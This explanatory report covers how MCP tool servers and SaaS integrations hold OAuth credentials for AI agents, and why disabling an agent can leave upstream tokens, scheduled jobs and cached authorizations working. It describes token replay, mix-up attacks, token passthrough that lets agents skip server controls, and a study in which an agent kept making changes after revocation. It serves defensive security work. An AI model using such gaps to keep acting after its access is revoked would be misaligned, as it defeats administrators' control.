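# Tool servers and integrations that hold credentials on an AI agent's behalf

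## Agents, tool servers and the tokens between them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling other software, such as a calendar, a customer database or a payment system. Agents often reach that software through a tool server, a program that offers the agent a list of actions ("find customer", "create event") and carries them out by calling other services. The service behind the tool server, which holds the data or provides the function, is the upstream service. It accepts only authorized requests, so the tool server needs a credential for it and usually stores that credential between requests.

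The agent and the tool server have separate credentials, though a user might picture only one. An administrator who wants to stop an agent can disable its agent identity, the account or client registration it uses to authenticate. Disabling the agent does not cancel the tool server's credential, which depends on a separate registration, often in another company's records.

Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, a fourfold increase within the year. An MCP server can run locally on the user's machine or remotely as a network service. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security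 in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched the internet for remote servers and confirmed 7,973 live ones.

### One request, two tokens

Suppose a sales manager asks an AI agent which customers' contracts expire in December. The contracts are in a customer database that an outside vendor runs. The agent calls the "search contracts" action on the company's tool server and attaches a token to the request. This is the agent-facing token, and the tool server does not pass it on.

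The tool server checks the token and creates a new request for the database. It attaches the upstream token, which the vendor issued to the tool server beforehand, perhaps months earlier. The database checks the upstream token and returns the records. The tool server passes them to the agent, which writes its answer.

| Step | Credential | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manager signs in | Password, passkey or similar | The company's login system |
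| The agent calls the tool server | Agent-facing token | The tool server |
| The tool server calls the customer database | Upstream token | The customer database |

Nothing in the last step has to mention the agent. From the database's side, a registered application has turned up with a valid token.

The middle step is often weak or missing. Of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 40.55% let any caller use their tools without authentication, 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, the protocol described below. Most of the open servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer-records server. Anyone who could connect to it could use its access to query more than 5,000 records, with names, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

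### How OAuth issues a token

OAuth is a protocol for giving an application limited access to an account without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with sharing passwords: the application has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, and a user can cut off one application only by changing the password, which cuts off all of them. In the document's example of using OAuth instead, a printing service fetches a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer logs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and the printing service receives its own credential.

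OAuth defines four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, usually a person. The client is the application that wants access, and the resource server holds the data. The authorization server prompts the owner for consent and issues tokens. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft revision that MCP builds on, keeps all four roles.

A tool server can act both as a resource server, checking the tokens an agent sends, and as a client, presenting tokens to an upstream service. Zhou and colleagues found this double role in 81 of the 119 OAuth-using MCP servers they could test end to end.

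Before a client application can request access, it needs a client ID, which identifies its registration to the authorization server. The client ID is not secret, and an application that runs on a server normally has a separate secret to prove that it is the registered one. Developers typically register by hand on the vendor's website, though dynamic client registration lets an application obtain a client ID automatically.

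Here is how the tool server in the example would get its upstream token, using the authorization code flow:

1. The manager clicks "connect" in the tool server's settings. The tool server sends the manager's browser to the database vendor's authorization server, along with its client ID and the scopes it wants. Scopes are named permissions, for example to read contracts but not to change them.
2. The manager logs in at the authorization server, which shows the requested access and asks for consent. The password never reaches the tool server.
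3. If the manager agrees, the authorization server records the permission. That record is the grant, and the tokens derive from it. The authorization server then sends the browser back to the tool server with a short-lived authorization code.
4. The tool server sends the code and its own secret straight to the authorization server, and gets an access token in return. The detour through a code keeps the access token out of the browser, where other software might read it.
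5. The tool server presents the access token with each request to the database until the token expires, usually after minutes or hours.
6. The tool server then presents a refresh token, which it received along with the access token, and gets a new access token. The manager does not have to be there.

OAuth's documents also use "grant" for what a client exchanges for a token, which in this flow is the code. The recorded permission matters more for revocation because it outlasts any single access token.

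A token also has an audience, which is the service the authorization server issued it for and the only one that should accept it. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes an attack that is possible without one. An agent hands its token to a malicious server, which replays it against another server that trusts the same login provider and does not check tokens carefully. With an audience in place, the agent-facing token works only at the tool server.

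Theft of an upstream token is harder to contain. Access tokens are commonly bearer tokens, which Hardt and colleagues define as tokens that work the same way for anyone who holds them. A thief who copies one can use it without logging in. Their draft recommends but does not require tying tokens to a cryptographic key that only the rightful client holds.

The draft leaves the lifetime of refresh tokens to the authorization server, and mentions a scheme in which the expiry date moves forward as long as the client uses the token at least once every seven days. Under that scheme, a tool server that runs one job a day holds a credential that effectively never expires. The authorization server can still revoke the token, for instance when the user withdraws the application's access, but somebody has to prompt it.

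OAuth solved the old problem with passwords by letting a user cut off one application without affecting the rest. But the vendor's records list the tool server as the application. If five agents use the same tool server under one client ID, the manager's list of connected applications has a single entry for all five.

### Who holds upstream credentials, and which kind

A remote MCP server with many users can get its upstream credentials by running the flow above for each user. A local server is usually simpler and reads a key from its environment, meaning the settings it receives when it starts up. The Model Context Protocol specification of November 2025 recommends that servers running as a local process get their credentials from the environment.

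An OAuth-connected SaaS integration can occupy the same position. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers use over the web, and an integration is a link that a customer sets up between two such products. A company might connect a sales chatbot to its customer database, or a workflow tool to its staff's mailboxes. Hardt's printing service is an early example, so the pattern is much older than AI agents. A web application keeps its tokens on its own servers, where the customers who gave consent cannot see them. A popular product holds tokens for many customers at once.

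An API is the interface a service offers to other programs, and an API gateway is an intermediary through which many agents reach many services. *Back to the Future*, a talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the Black Hat security conference, describes how such intermediaries manage tokens and includes the credential manager in Microsoft's Azure API Management as an example. Each stored record ties a token to one tool, one agent and one user. The agent keeps only a connection ID, which is not secret. When the agent needs to act, the intermediary either gives it the token or forwards its call with the token attached. The choice matters for revocation because an agent that has received a token may still have a copy.

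These holders also differ in what they store. The flow above produces a separate token for each user, which should carry no more than that user's permissions and lets the upstream service record whose access the tool server was using. The drawback is that the holder has to store a token for every connected user.

A shared service account is an account for a program instead of a person. The tool server logs in as itself (in OAuth, this is the client credentials grant), so every request reaches the database under the same name, whether it came from the finance director or a temp. The tool server has to distinguish between users because the database can't. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* warns MCP developers that an administrator's request should have different powers from an ordinary user's, and that the server must preserve this difference in its upstream requests.

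A static API key is a long string that the upstream service generates and an engineer pastes into a configuration file. It involves no consent page or refreshing, and it often has no expiry date, in which case it works until someone replaces or deletes it.

### Why the holder stores anything

A tool server has to store a refresh token so that it can get a new access token when the old one expires. Without the refresh token, it would have to send the user back through the consent page each time, possibly several times in an afternoon.

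Agents also do much of their work when nobody is present to approve it. An agent that checks for expiring contracts at two every morning relies on consent that a manager gave once, possibly long ago. Dissanayaka notes that an agent may act hundreds of calls after the grant, in ways the person never specifically pictured. OAuth has no step for checking whether the person still wants the agent to act.

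The upstream service, here the customer database, has no record of the agent. It has accounts for employees and registrations for applications, but the agent's identity is in the company's own login system. The agent-facing token's audience is the tool server, so the database should refuse it, and MCP's rules forbid the tool server from forwarding it. The tool server therefore needs a separate credential that the database accepts.

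Token exchange is a partial way around this. The tool server sends the agent-facing token to an authorization server and gets back a new token for the upstream service, which contains information about both the agent's client and the tool server. Stack Overflow recommends token exchange where the services behind the MCP server expect OAuth tokens. It is easier to arrange within one company than between two, because the upstream service has to trust the authorization server that made the exchange.

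### The confused deputy

A program can do damage with its own authority even if nobody steals a credential. The standard example is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory named SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information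 was lost.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could reject file names in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when someone added the extra permission. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

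Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would give the program a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass on.

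*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) reduces the story to four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. Gallo argues that AI agents and the services they call are prone to the same fault because they hold authority from several sources at once.

A tool server can meet all four conditions in routine use. Suppose the one in the earlier example uses a shared service account that can read every contract. A junior employee who is allowed to see only one region's contracts asks the agent for the whole country's. If the tool server runs the search without checking who asked, the database can check only the upstream token, which is valid for every region. Per-user tokens would stop this request, provided the tool server used the junior employee's token.

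## What stays valid when an agent's identity is revoked

When an administrator disables an agent, whether because it misbehaved or because nobody needs it any more, the tool server's upstream token stays valid. How much this matters depends on how the tool server checks its callers and on who or what else can make the server act.

### A worked example

The times in this example are invented. The sales manager's agent logs in at 10:00 and gets an agent-facing token that lasts 15 minutes. The tool server last renewed its upstream access token at 9:50, and that token lasts 60 minutes, so it expires at 10:50. The refresh token used to renew it has no fixed expiry. At 10:05 an administrator disables the agent.

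The agent-facing token may be a signed token, which contains the agent's identity, the audience, the expiry time and a cryptographic signature from the company's authorization server. The tool server can verify the signature without contacting any other server.

At 10:06 the agent requests a list of contracts. Its token has a genuine signature, the right audience and nine minutes left, so the tool server runs the search and the database returns the records. The token doesn't reflect the administrator's change because the authorization server issued it at 10:00, before the change was made.

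The token expires at 10:15. The tool server answers the agent's next call with a 401 error, as the Model Context Protocol requires for expired tokens. The agent's software then asks the company's authorization server for a new token. The authorization server refuses because the agent's identity is now disabled, so the agent loses access ten minutes after the administrator acted.

The upstream access token remains valid for another 35 minutes, until 10:50, and the database vendor has received no notice of the revocation. If the tool server needs to call the database after that, it can present the refresh token to get another one-hour access token, and it can still do this next week.

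Now suppose the tool server checks the token with the company's authorization server on every call. At 10:06 the authorization server replies that the token is no longer active, and the tool server rejects the request. The agent loses access at once, but the upstream tokens are in the same state as before.

| Time | If the tool server checks signed tokens itself | If it asks the authorization server on each call | Upstream tokens |
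| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:05, administrator disables the agent | Agent-facing token still works | Agent-facing token becomes inactive | Both valid |
| 10:06, agent requests contracts | Search runs | Tool server rejects the call | Both valid |
| 10:15, agent-facing token expires | Agent loses access | Agent already has no access | Both valid |
| 10:50, upstream access token expires | No change | No change | Refresh token valid |
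| 2:00 next morning, scheduled job starts | Job runs | Job runs | Tool server gets a new access token |

The ten-minute gap comes from checking tokens locally. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that a token can stay valid long after the reasons for issuing it have changed, and that the services accepting it typically have no direct channel to the issuer. A company can narrow the gap by issuing tokens that last five minutes instead of fifteen, but the tokens then have to be renewed more often.

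### Asking the authorization server

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015; RFC 7662) defines a standard form of the per-call check in the example, called token introspection. The tool server sends the token to the authorization server, along with its own credential so that strangers can't use the service to test guessed tokens. The reply has one required field, "active", which is either true or false. For an active token, the reply may also give the scopes, the client ID, the user and the expiry time. For an inactive token, it should give no reason, so the tool server can't tell whether the agent was disabled, the token expired or the token was made up.

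The check works only if the authorization server links the disabled agent to the tokens already issued to it. Richer requires the server to check whether a revocable token has been revoked, but leaves the exact meaning of "active" to each implementation. If a login system blocked new logins but left existing tokens marked as active, the agent in the example would keep working until 10:15 despite the extra check.

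Introspection also adds a network request to every tool call. To save traffic, the tool server may reuse a reply for a while, and Richer notes that a revoked token can still work during that time. If the tool server received a reply at 10:04 that the token was active and kept it for five minutes, the agent would have access until 10:09, even if the token was revoked at 10:05. Highly sensitive systems can turn this caching off.

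The alternative is to send revocations to the tool servers, so that they don't have to check for them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when delivery fails. They set up eight gateways that passed tool calls to a file store and a database, and two relay servers that each forwarded revocations to four of the gateways. When both relays worked, the gateways refused all 225 test calls after a revocation. The researchers then blocked the connection between one relay and its gateways. That relay still stored the revocation and reported success to the sender, but its four gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them.

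Those calls were 49.78% of the total, but that share follows from how the researchers divided the calls among the gateways, so it doesn't estimate how often this failure happens in practice. The experiment does show that the sender could not have noticed the problem from its own records, which were the same in both cases. Another test used an AI agent that chose its own calls. With one relay cut off, 344 calls got through after the revocation and made 145 changes to files or database records. With every gateway up to date, the agent attempted 31 calls and the gateways refused them all.

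### When the surviving upstream token matters

Disabling an agent can end its access through the tool server even though the upstream token is still valid. The agent never had that token. If the tool server calls the database only in response to a request with a live agent-facing token, and actually checks that token, the agent has no access after 10:15 at the latest, and the upstream token goes unused.

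The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an optional authorization scheme that requires a token with every request, even when several requests belong to one session. But a server that follows the scheme closely may still have jobs to finish, serve other callers, or have its stored tokens stolen.

### Jobs already started or scheduled

The agent might have started an hour-long export at 10:03, or asked the tool server weeks earlier to email the manager a list of expiring contracts at 2 a.m. every day. The tool server checked the agent's token when it accepted the request, but may not check it again when the work runs.

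The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had a standard format for long jobs since its November 2025 version, and the format became an extension named Tasks in the July 2026 version. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, gives video conversion and database migration as examples of work that needs this format. According to the Tasks specification, the server responds to the agent's call with a task ID and keeps working while the agent's software checks back for the result.

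The agent's software can also send a cancellation, but the specification calls this "cooperative", meaning the server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work. Once the agent is disabled, a server that checks tokens will reject the agent's cancel request. The extension has no request for listing tasks, which keeps callers from discovering each other's work. An administrator who doesn't have the task IDs therefore can't find the running jobs through MCP and has to go to whoever operates the tool server.

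*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of work that can continue after an agent appears to have stopped. The agent has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside provider. An operator cancels the task and gets a success response, revokes the token that started the work, and sees the local process exit. But the queue had already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a real transaction.

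The researchers tested versions of this in a small simulation without real outside services. Neither cancelling the task nor withdrawing the agent's authority at its source prevented an action that was already scheduled. The action failed only when they also put a barrier at the service that would carry it out. In the contracts example, the database could not apply such a barrier to one agent because every request it receives has the tool server's token. The tool server would have to apply the barrier, which would require a record of which agent asked for each job.

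Zhu and Wang object to stopping everything on the tool server, though that would be simpler, because a shared worker may also be doing legitimate work under somebody else's authority.

### Other callers with access to the same grant

Several agents may use the manager's connection to the customer database. If the administrator disables one agent, the others can keep using the connection, which is probably what the company wants. Problems arise when the tool server doesn't track which agents may use which grant.

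*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of 6,137 MCP servers and ran selected tools to confirm what the code did. Some servers never checked authorization. Many checked it once, stored the result and reused it for every later call, whoever made it. A smaller number tied the authorization to the caller and required a new one when a different caller appeared. Authorization was missing, cached or reused in 2,846 servers (46.4%). That figure includes servers with no authorization at all, so it doesn't show how many hold an upstream token that a stranger could use.

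On a server that reuses authorization, the manager connects the database once, and from then on any agent that can reach the server over the network gets the manager's access without having to steal anything. If the server doesn't check who is calling, disabling an agent's identity doesn't cut off this access. The agent's software can send a request at 10:20 with an expired token, or none, and still receive the contracts.

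Huang and colleagues examined 87 popular MCP-related projects, each with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, and found that eight had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. They attribute the reuse of authorization to the developers of individual servers, not to a flaw in MCP itself, though they note that MCP doesn't prescribe how widely a stored authorization should apply.

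### Theft from the server

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that tokens can leak from a server's cache or logs, and that an attacker's requests using those tokens look legitimate to the receiving service. A thief with the upstream token can call the database directly. Neither the tool server's checks on its callers nor shutting the server down prevents this. Thieves used stolen tokens this way in the Salesloft Drift case of August 2025 and the Context.ai case of 2026.

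In the example, a stolen access token works until 10:50. A stolen refresh token is worse, because the thief can use it to get new access tokens. This normally also requires the secret that the tool server uses to identify itself to the vendor, but the tool server may well store that secret with the refresh token.

Theft is also easy to misread because the thief's requests appear in the database's logs under the tool server's client ID, just as the agent's did. An administrator who noticed strange queries could disable the agent, see it lose access, and wrongly conclude that the problem was over.

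### Revoking the upstream token

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) define a standard request for revoking an OAuth token in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009). They designed it mainly for cleanup. When a user logs out of an application or uninstalls it, the application can tell the authorization server that it no longer needs its tokens, so that no forgotten grant stays open in the user's name. They write that the document isn't meant as a defence against theft.

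Only the client that received a token may use this request to revoke it. The authorization server first checks the client's credentials, then checks that the token belongs to that client. In the example, the client is the tool server, so the tool server can revoke its upstream token with the database vendor, but the company's administrator can't. The company's own authorization server can't revoke the upstream token either, because it didn't issue that token.

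The manager, as the resource owner, can also withdraw the grant, usually on a settings page at the vendor. The vendor can cancel tokens itself if it suspects an attack. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow for both, and expect client software to handle a token that stops working without notice.

What happens to related tokens depends on which token the client revokes:

- If the client revokes a refresh token, the authorization server should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, provided that it supports revoking access tokens at all. Support for revoking refresh tokens is mandatory, but for access tokens it is only a recommendation. Without it, the access token in the example would work until 10:50 even if the tool server revoked the refresh token at 10:06.
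- If the client revokes an access token, the authorization server may cancel the refresh token too, but doesn't have to. A tool server that revokes only its access token might be able to get a new one a second later.

A success response also doesn't prove that a working token was revoked. The authorization server sends the same response when the token was already invalid, because the client's goal is met either way. A script that sends a mistyped token will therefore report success while the real one still works. Lodderstedt and colleagues also mention that a revocation may reach some of a vendor's servers later than others.

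Deleting the token from the tool server's storage without a revocation request leaves the grant in place at the vendor, so any other copy of the token still works.

### What each action stops

An administrator has several actions to choose from, and they differ in how many other people they disrupt.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves | Who else it interrupts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disable the agent | New agent-facing tokens, and existing ones if the tool server checks each call with the authorization server | Signed tokens until they expire, jobs on the tool server, the upstream grant | Anyone else who uses the same agent |
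| End the agent's session | The current login or run | The agent's ability to log in again, jobs on the tool server, the upstream grant | Anyone working with the agent at that moment |
| Revoke the upstream grant | The refresh token and, at many vendors, its access tokens | At other vendors, access tokens until they expire; grants from other users | Every agent and job that relies on the same grant |
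| Disable the tool server's upstream client ID | New upstream tokens for all of the tool server's users | Possibly access tokens already issued, until they expire; any separate API keys | Every user and agent of that tool server |
| Rotate an API key | Every copy of the old key, once the upstream service rejects it | The tool server's access, as soon as somebody installs the new key | Every program with the old key, until somebody updates it |

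Ending the session does the least. It works for an agent stuck in a loop, but an agent that shouldn't have access can log in again.

Revoking the upstream grant is the narrowest action that works against a thief, but how much other work it interrupts depends on the kind of credential. If each user has a separate grant, revoking the manager's interrupts only the agents and jobs that depend on it. With a shared service account, the whole company may have only one credential, and revoking it stops everyone's work.

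Disabling the client ID has the widest effect, but the company may not be able to do it. If the tool server is a vendor's product, the vendor usually owns the registration, and disabling it would cut off all the vendor's other customers too. Rotating a key shuts out anyone with a stolen copy, but once the tool server has the new key, its scheduled jobs and any callers it accepts regain access.

If theft is suspected, the administrator has to act at the vendor as well as in the company's login system. The basic OAuth flow doesn't link the two steps, but *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points to a framework from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, for automatically notifying other systems of such events.

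### Tokens held in memory

Dhamsania (2026), in the VentureBeat article *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, advises developers against loading credentials once when a server starts and keeping them, because "a token living in process memory can't be meaningfully revoked".

A revoked token can stop working even while a tool server still holds a copy, because revocation changes the issuer's record of the token and doesn't require the issuer to reach the copies. Suppose the vendor revokes the upstream access token at 10:20 while the tool server has it in memory. If the database checks each token with the vendor's authorization server, the tool server's next request fails.

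The claim is closer to the truth for signed tokens that the database verifies itself. The database might then accept the token until 10:50, unless the vendor has an internal way to pass on the revocation. Lodderstedt and colleagues noted in 2013 that no standard for this existed. But the same delay would apply to a copy on a disk or in a password manager, because the delay depends on how the database checks the token.

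Fetching an API key for each call, instead of once at startup, lets a company cut off a tool server's access without the vendor's help. Many companies keep their API keys in a central store, and an administrator who deletes a key there may expect every server to lose access. A server that read the key at startup will keep using its own copy, perhaps for months, because the upstream service still accepts it. A server that fetches the key for each call and doesn't keep a copy will fail on its next call.

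A token vault is an intermediary that holds a credential and gives the agent only a reference to it. Otsuka and colleagues note that an administrator can also cut off the agent here, by cancelling the reference. The credential in the vault stays valid at the upstream service, so a thief who copied it could use it until the service revoked it.

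## The MCP authorization specification and its ban on token passthrough

The tool server in the contracts example checks the agent-facing token and then presents a different one to the customer database. Since June 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has required this separation for every server that follows its authorization rules. Earlier rules were looser about which tokens a server could accept, but they also linked the two tokens in a way that later versions dropped.

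### Five versions of the rules

MCP's first version, from November 2024, had no authorization rules. Each of the four versions since has changed how an agent gets its token.

| Version | Who issues the agent-facing token | How the agent's software gets a client ID | May the server forward the agent's token? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| March 2025 | The MCP server itself, or a separate authorization server | Dynamic client registration recommended | No rule |
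| June 2025 | An authorization server that the MCP server names | Dynamic client registration recommended | No |
| November 2025 | As in June | Client ID Metadata Documents recommended, dynamic registration optional | No |
| July 2026 | As in June, and the agent's software must check the issuer | Client ID Metadata Documents recommended, dynamic registration deprecated | No |

Under the Model Context Protocol's March 2025 rules, an MCP server could issue tokens to agents itself, and could first send the user to another company's login page. In the contracts example, the manager would log in with the database vendor, and the vendor's authorization server would give the tool server an upstream token. The tool server would then create its own token for the agent. It had to record which upstream token the agent's token was tied to, and check that the upstream token was still valid before accepting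 the agent's.

That check covered only one direction. If the manager withdrew the grant at the vendor, the agent's token was supposed to stop working at the tool server too. But if the company disabled the agent, no rule required the tool server to cancel the upstream token, though it could have identified that token from its record. The June 2025 version dropped the whole passage, including the requirement to keep the record.

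In June 2025 the Model Context Protocol defined a protected MCP server as an OAuth resource server, which checks tokens issued by an authorization server. One company can run both. The split suits a company that already has a login system, because the administrator can disable an agent in the same system that issues its tokens.

### Getting a token for one server

The first time the manager's agent uses the tool server, its software sends a request without a token. The tool server answers with a 401 error that includes the address of a metadata file, which lists one or more authorization servers whose tokens the tool server accepts. The June 2025 version of the specification required the server to give this address in its error response. The November 2025 version lets the server publish the file at a standard location instead.

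The agent's software chooses an authorization server from the list and fetches that server's metadata, which gives the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens. The November version added support for a second metadata format, OpenID Connect Discovery, according to its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Dissanayaka points out that with this process the software doesn't have to guess which authorization server to use and is harder to trick into using the wrong one.

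Next the software needs a client ID. If it uses dynamic client registration, the authorization server has to store a record for every client that ever registers, which Dissanayaka thinks scales badly when many clients are short-lived agents.

The November 2025 version recommended Client ID Metadata Documents, which require no advance registration, for software and servers with no earlier relationship. The client ID is the web address of a file that lists the application's name and its redirect addresses, where the authorization server may send the browser after login. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, the authorization server should fetch the file. It must check that the client ID in the file exactly matches the web address and that the file lists the redirect address in the login request.

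This kind of client ID identifies an application, and many agents may run the same application. If every copy of a desktop assistant has the same client ID, an administrator who blocks that ID blocks all of them. An authorization server can accept only client IDs from trusted domains. A client ID is weaker evidence of which application is asking when the software runs on a user's computer and the redirect address points back to the same machine. Another program on that machine can present the assistant's client ID, wait at the local address and collect the authorization code, while the user sees the assistant's real name on the consent page.

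The software then opens the authorization server's login page in the manager's browser. Its login request includes the tool server's address in the resource parameter, which RFC 8707 defines. The software must send the parameter again when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. If the authorization server supports the parameter, it makes that address the token's audience.

The login request also carries the first part of a protection called PKCE. The software generates a random secret, includes a hash of it in the request, and reveals the secret only when it exchanges the code. Someone who intercepts only the code can't use it. Since November 2025, the software must confirm from the metadata that the authorization server supports PKCE, and must stop if the server doesn't.

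### A token to accept and a token to reject

The tool server has to check the audience of every token it receives. Suppose the company also runs a document server for its agents, and both servers accept tokens from the company's authorization server. At 10:03 two requests reach the tool server with these tokens:

| Field | Token for the tool server | Token for the document server |
| --- | --- | --- |
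| Issuer (`iss`) | The company's authorization server | The company's authorization server |
| User (`sub`) | The sales manager | The sales manager |
| Client (`client_id`) | The sales agent | The sales agent |
| Audience (`aud`) | The tool server | The document server |
| Scope (`scope`) | `read` | `read` |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:15 | 10:15 |
| What the tool server must do | Accept the token | Reject it with a 401 error |

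Both tokens are genuine, name the same manager and agent, and expire in twelve minutes. A tool server that checked only the signature and expiry time would accept either, making it vulnerable to tokens replayed from the document server.

The check depends on the authorization server supporting the resource parameter. The software must send the parameter either way, but an authorization server that ignores it may issue a token with no useful audience. The tool server must then verify in some other way that the token was meant for it, or reject the token. A developer whose login system ignores the parameter will probably be tempted to skip the check, because rejecting these tokens would prevent any agent from connecting.

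A token with the right audience can still have too little scope. If the agent uses the `read` token to try to change a contract, the tool server should answer with a 403 error that names the missing scope, and the software can ask the manager to approve it. Under the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 rules, the software is supposed to request its earlier scopes along with the new one so that it doesn't lose permissions, which means an agent's permissions tend to grow as it works.

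### Checking the issuer

The July 2026 version added a defence against mix-up attacks, which target the login step. An agent's software deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker may control one of them. Suppose the manager connects the agent to a malicious tool server whose metadata names the attacker's authorization server. That authorization server redirects the manager's browser to the company's real login page. The manager logs in, and the company's authorization server sends a code back to the agent's software. Because the software started this login with the attacker's server, it sends the code there, and the attacker can exchange it for a token.

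The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that PKCE doesn't help because the software sends its secret to the attacker along with the code. The resource parameter doesn't help either if the attacker's server intercepts the request before the honest server receives it.

Under the new rule, the software records the name of the authorization server it expects before it opens the browser. An honest authorization server should include its own name, the issuer, in its response. The software must compare the two names, character by character, before it sends the code anywhere. In the attack above, the response contains the name of the company's server, but the software recorded the name of the attacker's, so it stops.

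If the response has no issuer, the software must reject it when the authorization server's metadata indicated that one would be included. Otherwise, the software may go ahead. The rule therefore doesn't protect an honest authorization server that never sends its issuer. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page says a later version is expected to require the issuer in every response.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the agent's software must also store its client credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them, and must register again if a tool server switches to a different authorization server. Dynamic client registration is deprecated but stays available for authorization servers that don't support metadata documents. It should remain until at least July 2027, because a new policy gives deprecated features at least twelve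 months before removal.

All of these checks protect the token that the agent's software sends to the tool server. When the tool server logs in to the database vendor, it acts as an ordinary OAuth client, and MCP's rule for agents' software doesn't apply to it.

### Token passthrough and the case against it

In token passthrough, a tool server accepts a token from an agent without checking that the token was meant for that server, then forwards it to the upstream service. This can happen in two ways. If the upstream service is a database, for example, the agent might get a token from the database vendor and give it to the tool server, which attaches it to its own request. Or the agent might send a token whose audience is the tool server, and the database might accept the forwarded copy because it doesn't check audiences.

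Under MCP, a server must not accept a token issued for another service or pass on the token it received. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) called passthrough an "anti-pattern" in June 2025. The current edition still does, and gives four groups of reasons.

The most practical reason for the ban is that passthrough lets agents get around controls. The tool server may limit how many requests an agent can make, check each request or watch for unusual traffic. For example, a tool server might offer only a contract search that returns 50 records at a time, but an agent with a token for the database can skip the server and ask for everything the token allows.

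Passthrough also makes records less useful to investigators. The tool server may be unable to read a token that the vendor issued, in which case it can't tell one agent from another. The database's log shows the identity in the token but not that the request came through the tool server. If the server doesn't check tokens, someone with a stolen token can also extract data through it.

Separate tokens also leave a gap in the records, which weakens the record-keeping argument for the ban. The database's log shows the tool server but not the agent. The tool server has checked the agent's token, though, so it can log which agent made each call. An investigator can then combine the two logs, if the tool server keeps such a log and someone at the company can get it.

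The guide's third concern is trust between services. A database vendor may have approved the tool server based on assumptions about where its requests come from and how it behaves, and forwarded tokens undermine those assumptions. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others.

Finally, a server that only relays requests today may need its own controls later, and they are easier to add if the tokens are already separate. This is good engineering advice, but it doesn't describe a way for an attacker to gain access.

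### Where the upstream token comes from

Because the specification bans token forwarding, the tool server in the contracts example needs its own token from the vendor's authorization server, which need not be connected to the company's authorization server.

The November 2025 version added a way for a tool server to ask for an upstream token in the middle of a task, called URL mode elicitation. It works like this:

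1. The agent calls "search contracts", and the tool server finds that it has no upstream token for the manager.
2. The tool server replies with a web address. The agent's software shows the manager the full address and asks for permission to open it.
3. The manager opens the page in a browser, logs in with the database vendor and approves the tool server's access.
4. The vendor's authorization server sends a code to the tool server, which exchanges it for tokens and stores them under the manager's identity.
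5. The agent's software repeats the call, and this time the search runs.

Because the tokens are kept separate, the vendor's token never passes through the agent's software or the language model. If someone tricks the agent into revealing all the data it holds, that data won't include the vendor's token.

The third step of the procedure is vulnerable. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) describes a malicious user, Alice, who gets such a web address from a tool server and persuades a colleague, Bob, to open it. Bob approves the connection, thinking it is his own, and the tool server stores the tokens for his account under Alice's name. The server must therefore verify that the person who opens the page is the person whose agent made the request.

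The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) makes the tool server responsible for "storing and managing the third-party tokens" and notes that it must be stateful, meaning it must keep information between requests. But the same July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions, so there is no longer a session whose end might prompt a tool server to delete a token.

### What forwarding would have made easier

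Passthrough has one advantage for revocation, which is that the administrator could cut off all of the agent's access in one place. Suppose the database accepted tokens from the company's authorization server and checked with that server on every call. When the administrator disabled the agent at 10:05, the database itself would refuse the 10:06 request. The tool server would have no stored upstream token, so the job scheduled for 2:00 a.m. would fail, and a thief who broke into the tool server would find only tokens with a few minutes left.

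This only works if the database checks the token with the company's authorization server. If it only verified the signature, the token would work until 10:15. The vendor would also have to accept tokens from the login system of every customer that wanted this arrangement. If the vendor issued the forwarded token instead, the advantage would mostly disappear, because disabling the agent at the company doesn't cancel the vendor's token.

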